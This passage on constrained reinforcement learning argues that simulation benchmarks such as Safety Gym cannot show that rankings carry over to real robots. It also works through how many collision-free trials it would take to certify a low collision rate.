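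The main comparisons of constrained algorithms, from the 2017 CPO experiments to CRAX, all took place in simulation. Yuan and colleagues also used only simulation so that more researchers could use their suite, but they acknowledged that real-robot experiments would eventually matter. None of these comparisons can show whether an algorithm's rank on a benchmark predicts its rank on real robots.

A direct test would be to train the same algorithms in simulation and on a physical robot, score them by the same rules and compare the two rankings. Demonstrating one algorithm on one robot would not be enough, since a lower-ranked algorithm might have worked just as well. With eight algorithms, as in the 2023 comparison, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The simulated ranking would also have to be stable, and in the 2023 comparison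 it changed with the code.

Without such a test, a failure on the benchmark is more informative than a success. A Safety Gym agent has accurate sensors, familiar kinds of hazard, unlimited resets and a cost signal that never misses a violation it was built to detect. If an algorithm can't keep to a loose limit under these conditions, developers have good reason not to rely on it for a similar task on a real robot. CPO failed in this way on four navigation tasks, in three separate programs. But it kept to the limit on the velocity tasks, and better settings might help it on navigation, so these failures don't rule it out everywhere.

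A pass can't certify an algorithm in the same way, partly because the tests are so short. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips a day and its owner will accept one serious collision in 90 days, or one in 9,000 trips. If a policy completes 20 test episodes without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per trip, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 9,000, developers would need about 27,000 trips in a row without a collision, which would take the real robot 270 days. A fast simulator could run that many sooner, but the result would apply only to the simulated robot and the layouts the simulator generates.
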